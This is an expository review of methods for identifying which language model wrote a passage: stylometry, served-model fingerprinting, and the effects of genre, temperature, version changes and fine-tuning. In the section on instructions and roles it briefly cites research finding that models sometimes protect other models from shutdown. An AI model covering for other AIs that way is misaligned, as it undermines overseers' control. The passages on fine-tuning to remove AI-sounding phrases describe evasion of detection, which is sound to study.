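Eder's experiment used Delta to attribute longer and longer samples until its accuracy levelled off. No one seems to have repeated it with language models as the authors, though this would be easy, since models can produce as much text as the researcher wants.

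Tests of other methods suggest that AI text can be attributed from fewer than 5,000 words. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, sorted short encyclopaedia-style summaries into seven classes. Their best result was a Matthews correlation of 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Sun and colleagues' neural classifier stayed above 90% on paragraphs of 100 words or fewer.

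These classifiers had several advantages over Delta applied to a novel. They used grammar, punctuation or word order as well as word frequencies, and they had many examples from each source. They were also tested on the same kind of text they learned from, whereas two novels by one author can differ in setting, characters and narrator. These advantages make it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from models writing more uniformly than people. An editor whose passage is unlike the comparison texts probably won't get these results, and Eder's figures may be closer to what plain word counts can do.

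### Evidence from whole books

At the other extreme, *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to attribute entire AI-written books. Its dataset, GhostWriteBench, contains 325 books written by ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The books average 49,000 words, nearly a hundred times the length of the editor's passage.

Their attribution method, TRACE, uses a small, old language model, GPT-2, instead of counting words. For each token in a book, it uses GPT-2 to calculate one of two numbers. One is the token's rank among GPT-2's predictions, which is the other meaning of "rank" described earlier. The other is the entropy of those predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. TRACE then records each pair of neighbouring values on a grid. A model that tends to follow one predictable word with another fills a different part of the grid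 from a model that alternates between predictable and surprising words. To attribute a new book, TRACE finds the known book with the most similar grid.

With 10 to 35 training books per model, the best version of TRACE had an average F1 score of 0.96 on familiar genres and 0.82 on unfamiliar ones. With three to five books, the scores fell to 0.67 and 0.49. With plenty of training books, a simpler classifier that used sequences of characters and parts of speech did as well as TRACE on familiar genres and better on unfamiliar ones (0.92), but it did much worse with few.

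Shetty and colleagues also limited how much of each book TRACE could use. Performance levelled off at about 10,000 tokens for the entropy-based version and 50,000 for the rank-based version. They describe adapting the method to fewer than 10,000 tokens as an open problem. Short texts are difficult partly because they would leave most of the grid empty. A 50 by 50 grid has 2,500 cells, and a 500-word passage has perhaps 650 pairs of neighbouring tokens to put in them.

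A later benchmark, *MultiGhostBench* (2026), extends the task to several languages and also tests TRACE, but it too uses books. High accuracy on books may be useful to a publisher who suspects that a model wrote a whole manuscript. It shows little about accuracy on a 500-word passage, because a method can average out much more noise over 49,000 words.

### Identifying a served model from chosen questions

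Even a few words can be very informative when the investigator chooses the question. A customer can use this method to audit a served model, which is one that a company runs on its own computers and sells access to. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 served models trivial questions with one-word answers, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100".

The answers are far from random. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time in English. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and GPT-4o mostly chose 42, 37 or 57. Bruckner used ten such tasks in four languages and usually repeated each question 30 times (15 for expensive models). The 40 resulting sets of answer frequencies form the model's fingerprint. Collecting all 165 fingerprints cost under $35.

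To verify a seller's claim, the customer uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the seller's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the same model. The customer accepts the claim if the average divergence is below a threshold. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors. This rate was 7.3% with all 40 questions and 10.6% with eight questions and 15 answers to each (120 words in total).

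Identifying a model's family was harder than checking a claimed identity. The closest fingerprint belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

Bruckner also found suspicious cases among the models on sale. Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, was as close to an openly available Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are. Of 34 pairs in which two sellers offered the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner stresses that this does not prove fraud, because a seller may have updated the model or compressed it to save memory. Bruckner cites an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues, which found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not match those of Meta's original weights.

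The method needs a trusted copy for comparison, and its accuracy falls when that copy runs on a different company's system. Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, since their answers come from a different process.

Newer studies identify the exact model from a fixed list. In *Forty Questions* (2026), forty one-word answers identified the correct model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) needed only one response, a list of 294 integers, to identify the model among 51 candidates with 92.7% accuracy.

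The editor's passage is longer than Bruckner's 120 words, but it is weaker evidence. When a customer asks for a random number 15 times, all 15 answers come from the same set of probabilities, so their frequencies estimate those probabilities. In a passage, each word follows a different context, so the editor sees only one draw from each set of probabilities. The editor also doesn't know the prompt, and so can't recreate the conditions to see what each candidate would have written.

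Schnell describes this as the difference between inspecting a finished text and interrogating its source. An interrogator can choose questions that maximize the total variation distance between two candidates, and can base each question on the previous answer. With a finished text, the distance depends on what the writer happened to be asked. An editor who suspects a particular service can still put Bruckner's questions to it, but the answers would identify the model the service runs now, not the one that wrote the passage.

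## Changes of subject, genre, settings and model version

The editor can collect as much text as they like from each candidate model, but they don't know what request, settings or model version produced the passage. To attribute it, they have to assume that the comparison texts match the passage in these respects. If they don't match, a difference in word frequencies may be due to the mismatch rather than the source.

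### How genre changes the counts

A change of subject changes the content words in a text, and a change of genre also changes the function words, which stylometrists prefer to count. Recipes consist mostly of commands, so they rarely contain "was" or "he", which are common in biographies. Patents use "the" and "of" often because they describe parts at length ("the upper end of the arm of the lever"). A model that writes all three will have a different word-frequency profile for each, and the average of the three may not resemble any of them.

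For rank-frequency curves, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* shows how large the effect can be. These are its exponents for the 2,000 most common words in three collections, each in its human version and as rewritten by three models:

| Collection | Human | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answers | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Web pages | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
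| Scientific papers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Going from web pages to forum answers raises each model's exponent by 0.09 to 0.18, while the three models differ by less than 0.03 on web pages. The forum collection has fewer words than the web pages, so its steeper curve isn't a result of length. Qwen's exponent on forum answers is 0.92, and someone who compared it with exponents from the scientific papers would pick Llama 2, whose 0.91 is the closest. The spread of q across domains in Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin's study poses the same problem.

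### Learning the prompts instead of the model

A classifier can use any difference between its training texts. If a researcher collects Claude's texts from a cookery site and GPT's from a legal one, a classifier could score nearly 100% by relying on words such as "oven" and "defendant", which reflect the subject of the texts rather than the style of either model.

The usual control is to give every candidate model the same prompts, so that subject can't separate them, although each may still respond to that subject in its own way. A second precaution is to keep the training prompts out of the test. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) shows why this matters. Several models analysed 55 political statements, five times each. Dietrich scored the similarity of the texts from 0 (no words in common) to 1, with more weight on uncommon words. Two analyses of the same statement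 by the same model had an average similarity of 0.59. For the same model on different statements, the average was 0.10, barely above the 0.08 for texts by different models. A classifier trained on four analyses of a statement could therefore recognise the fifth partly from its content.

Researchers can also remove topic words, either by counting only function words or by dropping any word that is missing from many of the texts. The second method works only if the texts cover several subjects. *Beyond "AI Language"*, by Karolina Rudnicka and Thomas Juzek, dropped words that were missing from more than half of the files, but all the files were about health misinformation, so "vaccines", "conspiracy" and "misinformation" remained. Neither method removes the effect of genre on the frequency of words like "was" and "of".

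The most direct test is to train on some genres and test on others. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a study of human authors, found that the standard ways of training a search engine are poorly suited to this task, because they teach it to match documents by subject, which an attribution system has to ignore. With training examples chosen to avoid this problem, the study's system placed a correct match among its top eight results more often than the previous best system did, by 22 and 34 percentage points on two cross-genre benchmarks.

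Ko and colleagues ran a test of this kind on language models. They gave the same prompts to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, aimed for answers of 90 to 220 words, and kept a prompt only if all five answers were usable. The training texts were news, encyclopaedia articles, academic writing and product reviews, and the test texts were patents and answers in the style of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. A version of Sun and colleagues' neural classifier, retrained on this data, was right 99.6% of the time on the familiar genres and 95.0% on the new ones, compared with 20% for guessing.

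That loss is small, but its size may depend on the breadth of the training texts. On an older benchmark, OpenTuringBench, the same type of classifier fell from 90% to 41% when the domain changed. Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, still reached 96% on the same test.

ATLAS trains a small add-on to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for each family, so that the combination predicts that family's text as well as possible. To attribute a passage, it compares the probabilities that the five versions assign to each token, and caps how much any one token can count. Suppose that one token is 1,000 times as probable under GPT as under Claude, while each of 100 others is 7% more probable under Claude. Multiplying the ratios would attribute the passage to GPT because of that one token, but with the cap it is attributed to Claude. The cap matters when the genre changes, because an unfamiliar subject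 can produce a few very misleading words.

These are neural methods that use word order as well as word choice. StatEnsemble, which combines simpler statistics such as how predictable the text is to another language model, did worse, falling from 74% to 58% on the new genres. The comparison did not include a plain count of common words, so it is unclear how far Delta's accuracy would have fallen.

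### Instructions and assigned roles

A user can ask a model to write like a lawyer, and a company can build such an instruction into its product. Dietrich's study comes from work on a system in which models are assigned to assess political claims as critical, balanced or charitable advocates. Whether these models can recognise one another matters because earlier research found that models sometimes protect other models from being shut down. Removing names from the prompts would not be enough if the models could still identify one another by writing style.

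Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed the 55 statements with the same instructions and a temperature of 0.3. A fifth class, "unknown", contained texts by a Qwen model and a Llama model. Dietrich then trained T5, a small language model with 220 million parameters, to classify the texts by source.

T5's average F1 score was 0.991 when no statement appeared in both training and test data, and 0.996 when statements could appear in both, so familiar content helped very little. On 24 entirely new statements, it scored 0.978. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.705 on the four named models when asked to name the sources without any examples, and 0.996 with 40 labelled examples.

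The four models wrote differently even when given the same role. The study does not show whether a profile collected under one role would work for another, because all its texts came from the same instructions. Some of the habits probably come from the task. GPT-5.2 often used the phrase "not verifiable as stated", which would help to identify it among political fact-checks but would seldom appear in a short story. The "unknown" class is also easier to identify than a real open set, because T5 had trained on examples of it.

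Gemini was the hardest to identify, with an F1 score of 0.945 on the new statements against 1.000 for Claude. Its analyses of different statements also resembled one another slightly less than the other models' analyses did. Dietrich suggests that Gemini's style depends more on context. If so, a mismatch between the passage and the comparison texts will reduce accuracy more for some candidate models than for others.

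Ko and colleagues told the models to adopt a persona for the patents and the Stack Exchange answers, but not for the training texts. The fall from 99.6% to 95.0% therefore includes the effects of both persona and genre, and their combined effect was small. The test does not separate the two effects or include instructions aimed directly at word choice, such as "use contractions" or "write in short notes".

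### Temperature

Temperature changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the software draws one. If a token's original probability is p, then at temperature T it becomes

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. Lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already most probable, and higher ones even out the choice. Here is an example with three possible tokens:

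| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| its | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Lowering the temperature makes "the" more frequent where it is the model's most probable next word, and usually less frequent where it is the second or third most probable. The overall effect depends on how often each case occurs, so an analyst can't correct a word-frequency profile for temperature with a simple formula and would have to generate new text at the other setting.

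Temperature also affects how quickly a text uses new words. Heaps's law describes this growth. If V is the number of different words in the first n words of a text, then

$$V(n) = Kn^{\beta}$$

where K is a constant and β is less than 1. With β = 0.8, doubling the length of a text multiplies its vocabulary by about 1.74. In practice β falls as a text gets longer. For Hardy's prose, it was only about 0.4 between 200,000 words and a million.

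Mikhaylovskiy tested Heaps's law and Zipf's law on texts from eleven open-weight models in the Qwen, Llama, Granite and Mixtral families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote 40 to 50 texts at each temperature from 0.4 to either 1.5 or 2.5, in steps of 0.1. Each text started from a single random token and was at least 24,000 tokens long.

At low temperatures, the models soon began to repeat themselves and stopped producing new tokens, so most of these texts did not follow Heaps's law even roughly. At high temperatures, the smaller models wrote gibberish. Zipf's law fitted best at temperatures between these extremes. The best temperature was between 1.0 and 1.2 for most of the base models (those not trained to follow instructions). For the three larger Llama models it was between 1.3 and 1.5, and even there the fit was worse than for human books. Training to follow instructions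 raised the best temperature slightly for most model families and a lot for Qwen. Model size and prompt length had no clear effect on the best temperature.

Mikhaylovskiy concludes that temperature affects these patterns much more than a model's training data or design does. This would make it harder to identify a model from its curve without knowing the temperature. However, he measured how well the law fitted, not how the exponent changed. An older paper, *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018), measured the exponent for LSTMs, a kind of neural network that was common before today's models. Lower temperatures gave steeper curves. At a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9, the exponent matched that of Dickens's writing.

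*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* appears to be more reassuring. Llama 3 rewrote three of the collections at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. According to the study, the differences from human text went the same way every time: a flatter curve for common words and a steeper one for rarer words. (For scientific papers, the study's own figures show almost no difference in the common words.)

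I think the two results are compatible, because the tasks were very different. A model has far more opportunity to fall into a loop when it continues from a single token for 24,000 tokens than when it rewrites a paragraph of 40 to 170 words. Mikhaylovskiy also found that a long opening prompt usually improved the fit at low temperatures. The editor's 500-word passage is closer to the rewriting task, so the largest effects of temperature probably don't apply to it. A stable difference between human and AI text helps with detection, but attribution depends on the smaller differences between models, and the rewriting study varied the temperature for only one model.

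### What an investigator can infer without the settings

Settings other than temperature can also be hidden. To check whether they could reproduce older data, Rudnicka and Juzek reran Mistral 7B in 2026 on prompts that other researchers had used in 2024. They copied the known settings and left the rest at the software's defaults. Their two runs agreed closely, with 3,631 and 3,688 contractions per million words, but the original data had only 2,956. The model and prompts were the same, so something in the software or its defaults probably caused most of the difference.

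A 500-word passage rarely shows what settings produced it. Endless repetition suggests a low temperature and nonsense a high one, but an editor is unlikely to be considering either for publication. The editor can instead generate comparison texts under several plausible settings and see whether the attribution changes. If the passage is closest to Claude at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with and without a system prompt, then not knowing the settings matters little. If the closest model changes from one setting to the next, the word counts don't support naming any of them.

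Unknown settings also weaken the evidence when the answer stays the same. Suppose that the passage's word counts have these probabilities, in millionths:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 |

An editor who assumed a low temperature would report a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of A, while one who assumed a high temperature would report a ratio of 2 in favour of B. If the two temperatures are equally plausible for both models, the editor should average each row, which gives 5.5 for A and 1.5 for B, a ratio of about 3.7 in favour of A.

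If the editor suspects that someone used an ordinary chat assistant, it makes sense to collect the comparison texts through the same assistant, because the provider then applies its hidden settings without the editor needing to know them. This works only while the provider leaves the settings and the model unchanged.

### How habits change between versions

Providers replace their models often, and the replacement may write quite differently. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the digital marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human web articles with 90,000 by nine models on the same topics, and listed the words and phrases that each model used at least twice as often as people did. Of all the expressions on the lists for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, only 45% were on both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as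 Sol.

An October 2026 update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. The biggest change was in punctuation. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports 2.92 em dashes per thousand words for Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5. If em dashes occurred independently, about 77% of 500-word passages by Opus 5 would contain at least one, compared with less than 1% of those by Opus 5.5, so an editor who had learned to recognize Claude by its em dashes would miss almost all of the Opus 5.5 passages.

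These examples overstate the typical change, because Graphite picked them from thousands of expressions for being striking. Most are also too rare to matter in a short passage. All the models received the same fixed prompt, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of writing. Still, the changes had no common direction that an editor could allow for. Overall, Opus 5.5's word frequencies were closer to human ones than Opus 5's, while Astra's were further away than Sol's.

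*Beyond "AI Language"* provides better evidence on common words. Rudnicka and Juzek compared texts that six models wrote in 2024 with texts that six more models wrote from the same prompts in 2026. In their analysis of the 150 most common words, the main combined measure accounted for 37.6% of the variation and separated the models by generation more than by company. The differences included the kinds of words that stylometrists hoped would stay stable. The 2024 texts had more of "and", "to" and "can", and the 2026 texts had more of "because", "not", "but" and "is".

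One of the 2026 models, Mistral Nemo, fell on the 2024 side, which fits its mid-2024 release. The new runs of Mistral 7B also landed close to the old ones on this measure. Both results suggest that the shift comes from the models and not from the year they were run.

Contractions such as "don't" and "it's" show what this could do to an attribution:

| Model | Texts from | Contractions per million words | Expected in 500 words |
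|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 2,550 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1,085 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 5,502 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 30,612 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2026 | 1,236 | 0.6 |

Suppose that the editor has only the 2024 profiles and receives a passage by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 15 contractions. On this feature alone, the closest match is Llama 3.1 70B, which had the highest rate of the six older models. (Counting contractions takes some care too. Rudnicka and Juzek found eight different characters serving as apostrophes, and their first searches missed some of the contractions as a result.)

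Published writing offers less direct evidence of the same pattern. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that words typical of GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, were becoming less common in Korean research abstracts, while words typical of 2026 models were still becoming more common. The study recommends that researchers publish full frequency tables instead of fixed lists of suspicious words, so that others can update the lists as models change. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of English-language papers, found that all the models it tested strongly preferred "furthermore", except the relatively recent GPT-5 nano.

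### How quickly a profile expires

Ko and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when a profile is outdated. They trained each method on the oldest of four versions in every family and tested it on the three later ones, keeping the genres the same. Accuracy for the retrained version of Sun and colleagues' classifier fell from 99.6% to 72.0%, a much bigger drop than new genres had caused. When the genres were new too, it fell to 65.3%. ATLAS did better, at 84.3% with new versions alone and 74.3% with new genres as well. Using about thirty times as much training text from the old versions raised ATLAS's accuracy on new versions only from 80% to 84%.

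Some releases change a model's style less than this. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pairs of related models apart. With word and character features, the classifiers distinguished the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 with 59.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 4 Maverick with 68.9% accuracy. An old profile may therefore still work quite well after a minor update, but the editor can't know this without testing the new version.

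A company's models can remain similar in their word use even as it changes between versions. Desai and colleagues calculated Burrows's Delta between models, using many texts from each. Every Claude, GPT and Gemini model tested was closest to another model from its own company, whether the texts were stories, news articles or opinion pieces. So an editor with profiles of several recent versions may be able to identify the company even without a profile of the exact version.

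But some newer models have moved towards a competitor. Most of the latest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax releases, all from Chinese companies, were at a distance of 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model. Two random halves of one model's own texts were about 0.2 apart, so these models were nearly as close to a competitor as to themselves. Earlier releases from the same companies had been at least 0.27 away. A profile of Claude can therefore become less useful even if Claude does not change, because another candidate has come to resemble it. (Customers can also change a model's habits deliberately, by retraining it.)

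Human authors' styles also change over time. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) modeled individual writers' styles from their earlier texts and tested the models on later ones. Writers became less predictable as the gap between the texts grew, in all four genres it covered. But a person's style usually changes gradually, whereas a provider can switch all its users to a new model version in a day.

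The editor should therefore find out when the passage was written, if possible, and compare it with text from the versions available at that time. The date can rule out some candidates. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, so it is a very unlikely source for a story that reached the editor in August. Once a provider has withdrawn an older version, the editor must rely on text that someone saved while it was still running.

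## Fine-tuned and distilled models

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen and train it further. Companies also train their own models further before release, sometimes on text that a competitor's model wrote. If a passage came from a model trained in either way, its word frequencies may point to the company that built the original model, the company whose model wrote the training text, or neither.

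### How further training changes word frequencies

Fine-tuning works like the original training. The model predicts each token of an example in turn, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

Consider a single point in a text. The model gives each possible token j a score z_j and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

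If token y comes next in the example, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is −ln p_y. Its derivative with respect to z_j is p_j − 1 if j is the token that came next, and p_j if it is not. Now suppose that j comes next in a share q_j of the examples that reach this point. The average derivative is

$$q_j(p_j - 1) + (1 - q_j)p_j = p_j - q_j$$

Training therefore lowers the score of any token that the model uses more often than the examples do, and raises the score of any token it uses less often. The adjustment stops only when the two rates match. A model that starts 2% of its sentences with "However" will move towards 10% if that is the rate in the examples.

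A student model fine-tuned on a teacher model's text moves towards the teacher's word frequencies. With unlimited examples and capacity, the student would end up with the same probabilities as the teacher, and no method could tell their texts apart. Often, though, the teacher wrote only some of the examples. If it wrote a quarter of them and starts 10% of its sentences with "However", while the other examples do so 2% of the time, the student moves towards 4%. A third model with a rate of 4% would then match the student more closely than the teacher does.

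In practice, student models fall short of these targets because examples are limited and developers stop training early. Fine-tuning on one kind of text can also affect other kinds, because the same weights produce them all. For example, fine-tuning a model on customer-service replies may change how it writes a news article.

### Same examples, different models

Sun and colleagues ran two experiments that separate the effect of the original model from the effect of the fine-tuning data. In the first, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could distinguish the two models with 96.5% accuracy before fine-tuning and 59.8% afterward, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's. A classifier could distinguish the two copies with 98.9% accuracy.

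The fine-tuning examples clearly mattered more than the starting model. Both experiments measured attribution, but only in an easy case, with two known models and plenty of training samples from each. Neither showed that the copy of Qwen trained on Llama's responses would be mistaken for Llama. To test that, Sun and colleagues would have had to train a classifier on the original Llama and Gemma and run it on the copies.

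The 59.8% suggests that the models still differed somewhat after fine-tuning on the shared dialogues. The difference may come from the original models or from the fine-tuning itself. Suzuki and colleagues also measured attribution, and found that models trained on identical data could still be told apart if they differed in size, in optimisation settings or only in the random seed. A student model could therefore learn from a lot of its teacher's text and still not write exactly like the teacher.

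According to Modarres and colleagues, distilled models keep detectable fingerprints, and so do versions of one model that developers have adapted with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. To recognise an adapted version, however, an editor needs samples of its output, and may not know that the version exists. A profile of the original model might not fit, since McGovern and colleagues found the patterns they measured "susceptible to modification by fine-tuning".

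### Imitating an author and removing clichés

Some people fine-tune a model so that its writing no longer sounds AI-generated. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) studied AI imitations of 50 authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf and Han Kang, and fine-tuned models on the work of some of them. In a related experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert readers strongly preferred human writing to AI imitations when the model had only a prompt, but preferred the AI imitations when the model had been fine-tuned on an author's complete works.

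Neither study tested whether anyone could name the underlying model. Fine-tuning evidently changed the features that experts notice, but experts don't measure the frequencies of common words such as "of". By the argument above, training on Woolf's novels should move those frequencies towards Woolf's as well. How far they move is an open question, which researchers could test directly by computing Burrows's Delta between texts by the fine-tuned model, the original model and the author.

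*Antislop* (Paech et al., 2025) presents methods for removing the phrases that a model overuses. One method leaves the model unchanged and checks its output during generation. When a banned phrase appears, the software goes back and chooses different tokens. This removed every banned phrase, but it cut generation speed by 69% to 96% with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 phrases. The alternative is to identify a model's overused phrases automatically, build a training set from them, and train the model to avoid them.

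That training is meant to change little else about the model's probabilities. If it succeeds, an editor who looks for the model's favourite phrases will not recognise the model, but a profile of the 150 most common words might still match. Paech and colleagues measured how well they suppressed the phrases and whether the writing got worse. They left detection to future work and did not test attribution, so it is only a guess that the common-word profile would survive.

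### Five models name the source of 2,542 texts

Those experiments used small models with known training data. Desai and colleagues studied commercial and open-weight models that people use, most of which have undisclosed training data. They asked five leading models to name the source of texts by 34 models from 11 companies. The 34 models date from September 2024 to October 2026, and each wrote 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces from a shared set of prompts. After a few refusals, this gave 2,542 English texts. The median length was 2,008 words for stories, 874 for news and 1,008 for opinion pieces, so most are much longer than the editor's passage.

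The five judges listed the features that pointed to a source and quoted evidence for them. They had no list of candidates, no web access and no samples to compare. This is how often they named the right company:

| Judge | All texts | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Other eight companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% |
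| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The last two judges answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for 93% and 99% of all texts, so even their correct answers carry little information. The three stronger judges were no better at recognising their own company's writing than other companies'. Fable 5.2, for example, recognised 99.3% of the Claude texts and every text by OpenAI and Google.

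The judges usually named an older model from the same company instead of the exact version. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for almost none of the texts by models from 2026. A plausible reason is that its training data contained few texts labelled as coming from the newer models.

Opus 5.5 also judged 1,188 opinion pieces in seven other languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Polish. It named the right company for 47.4% of them, compared with 49.1% of the English pieces, so its accuracy does not depend on a handful of English words.

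### Recall, precision and length

The 99.8% is recall, the share of a source's texts that a judge attributes to it. Precision, the share of attributions that are right, was much lower. Fable 5.2 recognized nearly all the texts by Anthropic and OpenAI models, but it also attributed hundreds of other models' texts to these companies. It was right in 297 of its 587 "Anthropic" answers (51%) and 300 of its 776 "OpenAI" answers (39%).

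Answers given less often were more reliable. When Fable 5.2 named one of the eight other companies, it was right 79% of the time, and it was right nearly as often when it named Google. The other strong judges were less precise than Fable 5.2 about Anthropic and OpenAI. Opus 5.5 was right 42% of the time when it named Anthropic and 33% when it named OpenAI, while Argon was right 36% and 34% of the time, respectively.

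Precision depends on the judge's skill and on the mix of texts, so an editor's results with Fable 5.2 would vary with the kinds of text the editor receives. Here 21 of the 34 models came from the other eight companies. If the collection had contained only texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Fable 5.2's precision would have been close to 100% with the same skill.

Desai and colleagues also broke down accuracy by length, for the texts by the three largest companies only:

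| Words | Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 29 | 100% | 100% | 96.6% |
| 500–999 | 301 | 99.3% | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| 1,000–1,499 | 355 | 100% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| 1,500 or more | 288 | 100% | 97.9% | 99.0% |

Length made little difference, and Fable 5.2's only two mistakes were on texts of 521 and 525 words. This is encouraging for someone with a 500-word passage, but 29 texts is a very small sample. A judge with a true error rate of 10% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 29 right. Genre also varies with length, since the longest texts are mostly stories. More importantly, the table leaves out the companies that the judges found difficult, so it doesn't show whether a short text by Kimi or Qwen is harder to place than a long one.

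### New models that resemble Claude or GPT

Many of the wrong answers followed a pattern. Fable 5.2 recognised some companies' earlier models and then lost track of their newer ones:

| Model (company) | Released in 2026 | Right company | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January | 93% | Moonshot |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April | 77% | Moonshot |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | 0% | Anthropic |
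| Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba) | April | 89% | Alibaba |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | August | 1% | OpenAI |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | August | 0% | Anthropic |
| MiniMax M3 (MiniMax) | June | 0% | OpenAI |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | September | 5% | OpenAI |

Opus 5.5 and Argon gave the same answers for the newest models. All three attributed at least 89% of the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 texts to Claude.

Desai and colleagues computed Burrows's Delta between the models to check whether the texts really are similar. They used the 150 most common words and 16 other features, such as semicolons, dashes, sentence length and one-sentence paragraphs. Words make up 90% of the features, so the measure mostly compares word frequencies. They calculated the distances separately for stories, news and opinion pieces, using only prompts that both models had answered.

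Most of the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax releases were at a distance of 0.21 to 0.24 from a Claude or GPT model, nearly as close as two random halves of one model's texts were to each other (about 0.2). Qwen3.8 27B was the exception. The same companies' earlier releases were not that close to a Claude or GPT model.

The figure of 0.2 probably makes the new models look slightly more similar to Claude and GPT than they are. Each half contains only about 12 texts of each kind, while the comparisons between models use about 25. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so two full-sized samples from one model might be only about 0.14 apart. The halves also answer different prompts, so differences in subject add to the 0.2. By this rough estimate, a distance of 0.21 is a small but real difference in style.

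The Delta results agreed well with the judges' attributions. For each model from outside the three largest companies, Desai and colleagues calculated how much closer it was to Claude than to GPT, and compared this with the share of its texts that the judges attributed to Claude. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical orderings. For example, MiniMax's M2.5 was closest to Claude Sonnet 4.6 by Delta, and the judges mostly answered "Claude" for it. MiniMax's M3 was closest to GPT-5.6 Sol in news and opinion pieces, and the judges mostly answered "GPT" for it.

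This is the best evidence so far that common-word profiles distinguish current providers, but it comes from large samples of roughly 20,000 to 50,000 words per model for each kind of writing. Desai and colleagues did not use Delta to attribute single texts.

### Unfamiliar models and a shared style

A new model might resemble Claude because it learned from Claude's outputs. Desai and colleagues consider two other explanations. The first is that the judges were unfamiliar with the new models and defaulted to a famous name. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, after Fable 5.2's stated knowledge cutoff in June, so Fable 5.2's training data probably contained little or no K3 text.

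Unfamiliarity explains some of the mistakes. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of the texts by Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, to Claude, and Argon attributed 93% to Claude. Both seem to have guessed, since neither found many of Claude's typical traits in the texts. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 57% of Kimi K2's texts to Moonshot.

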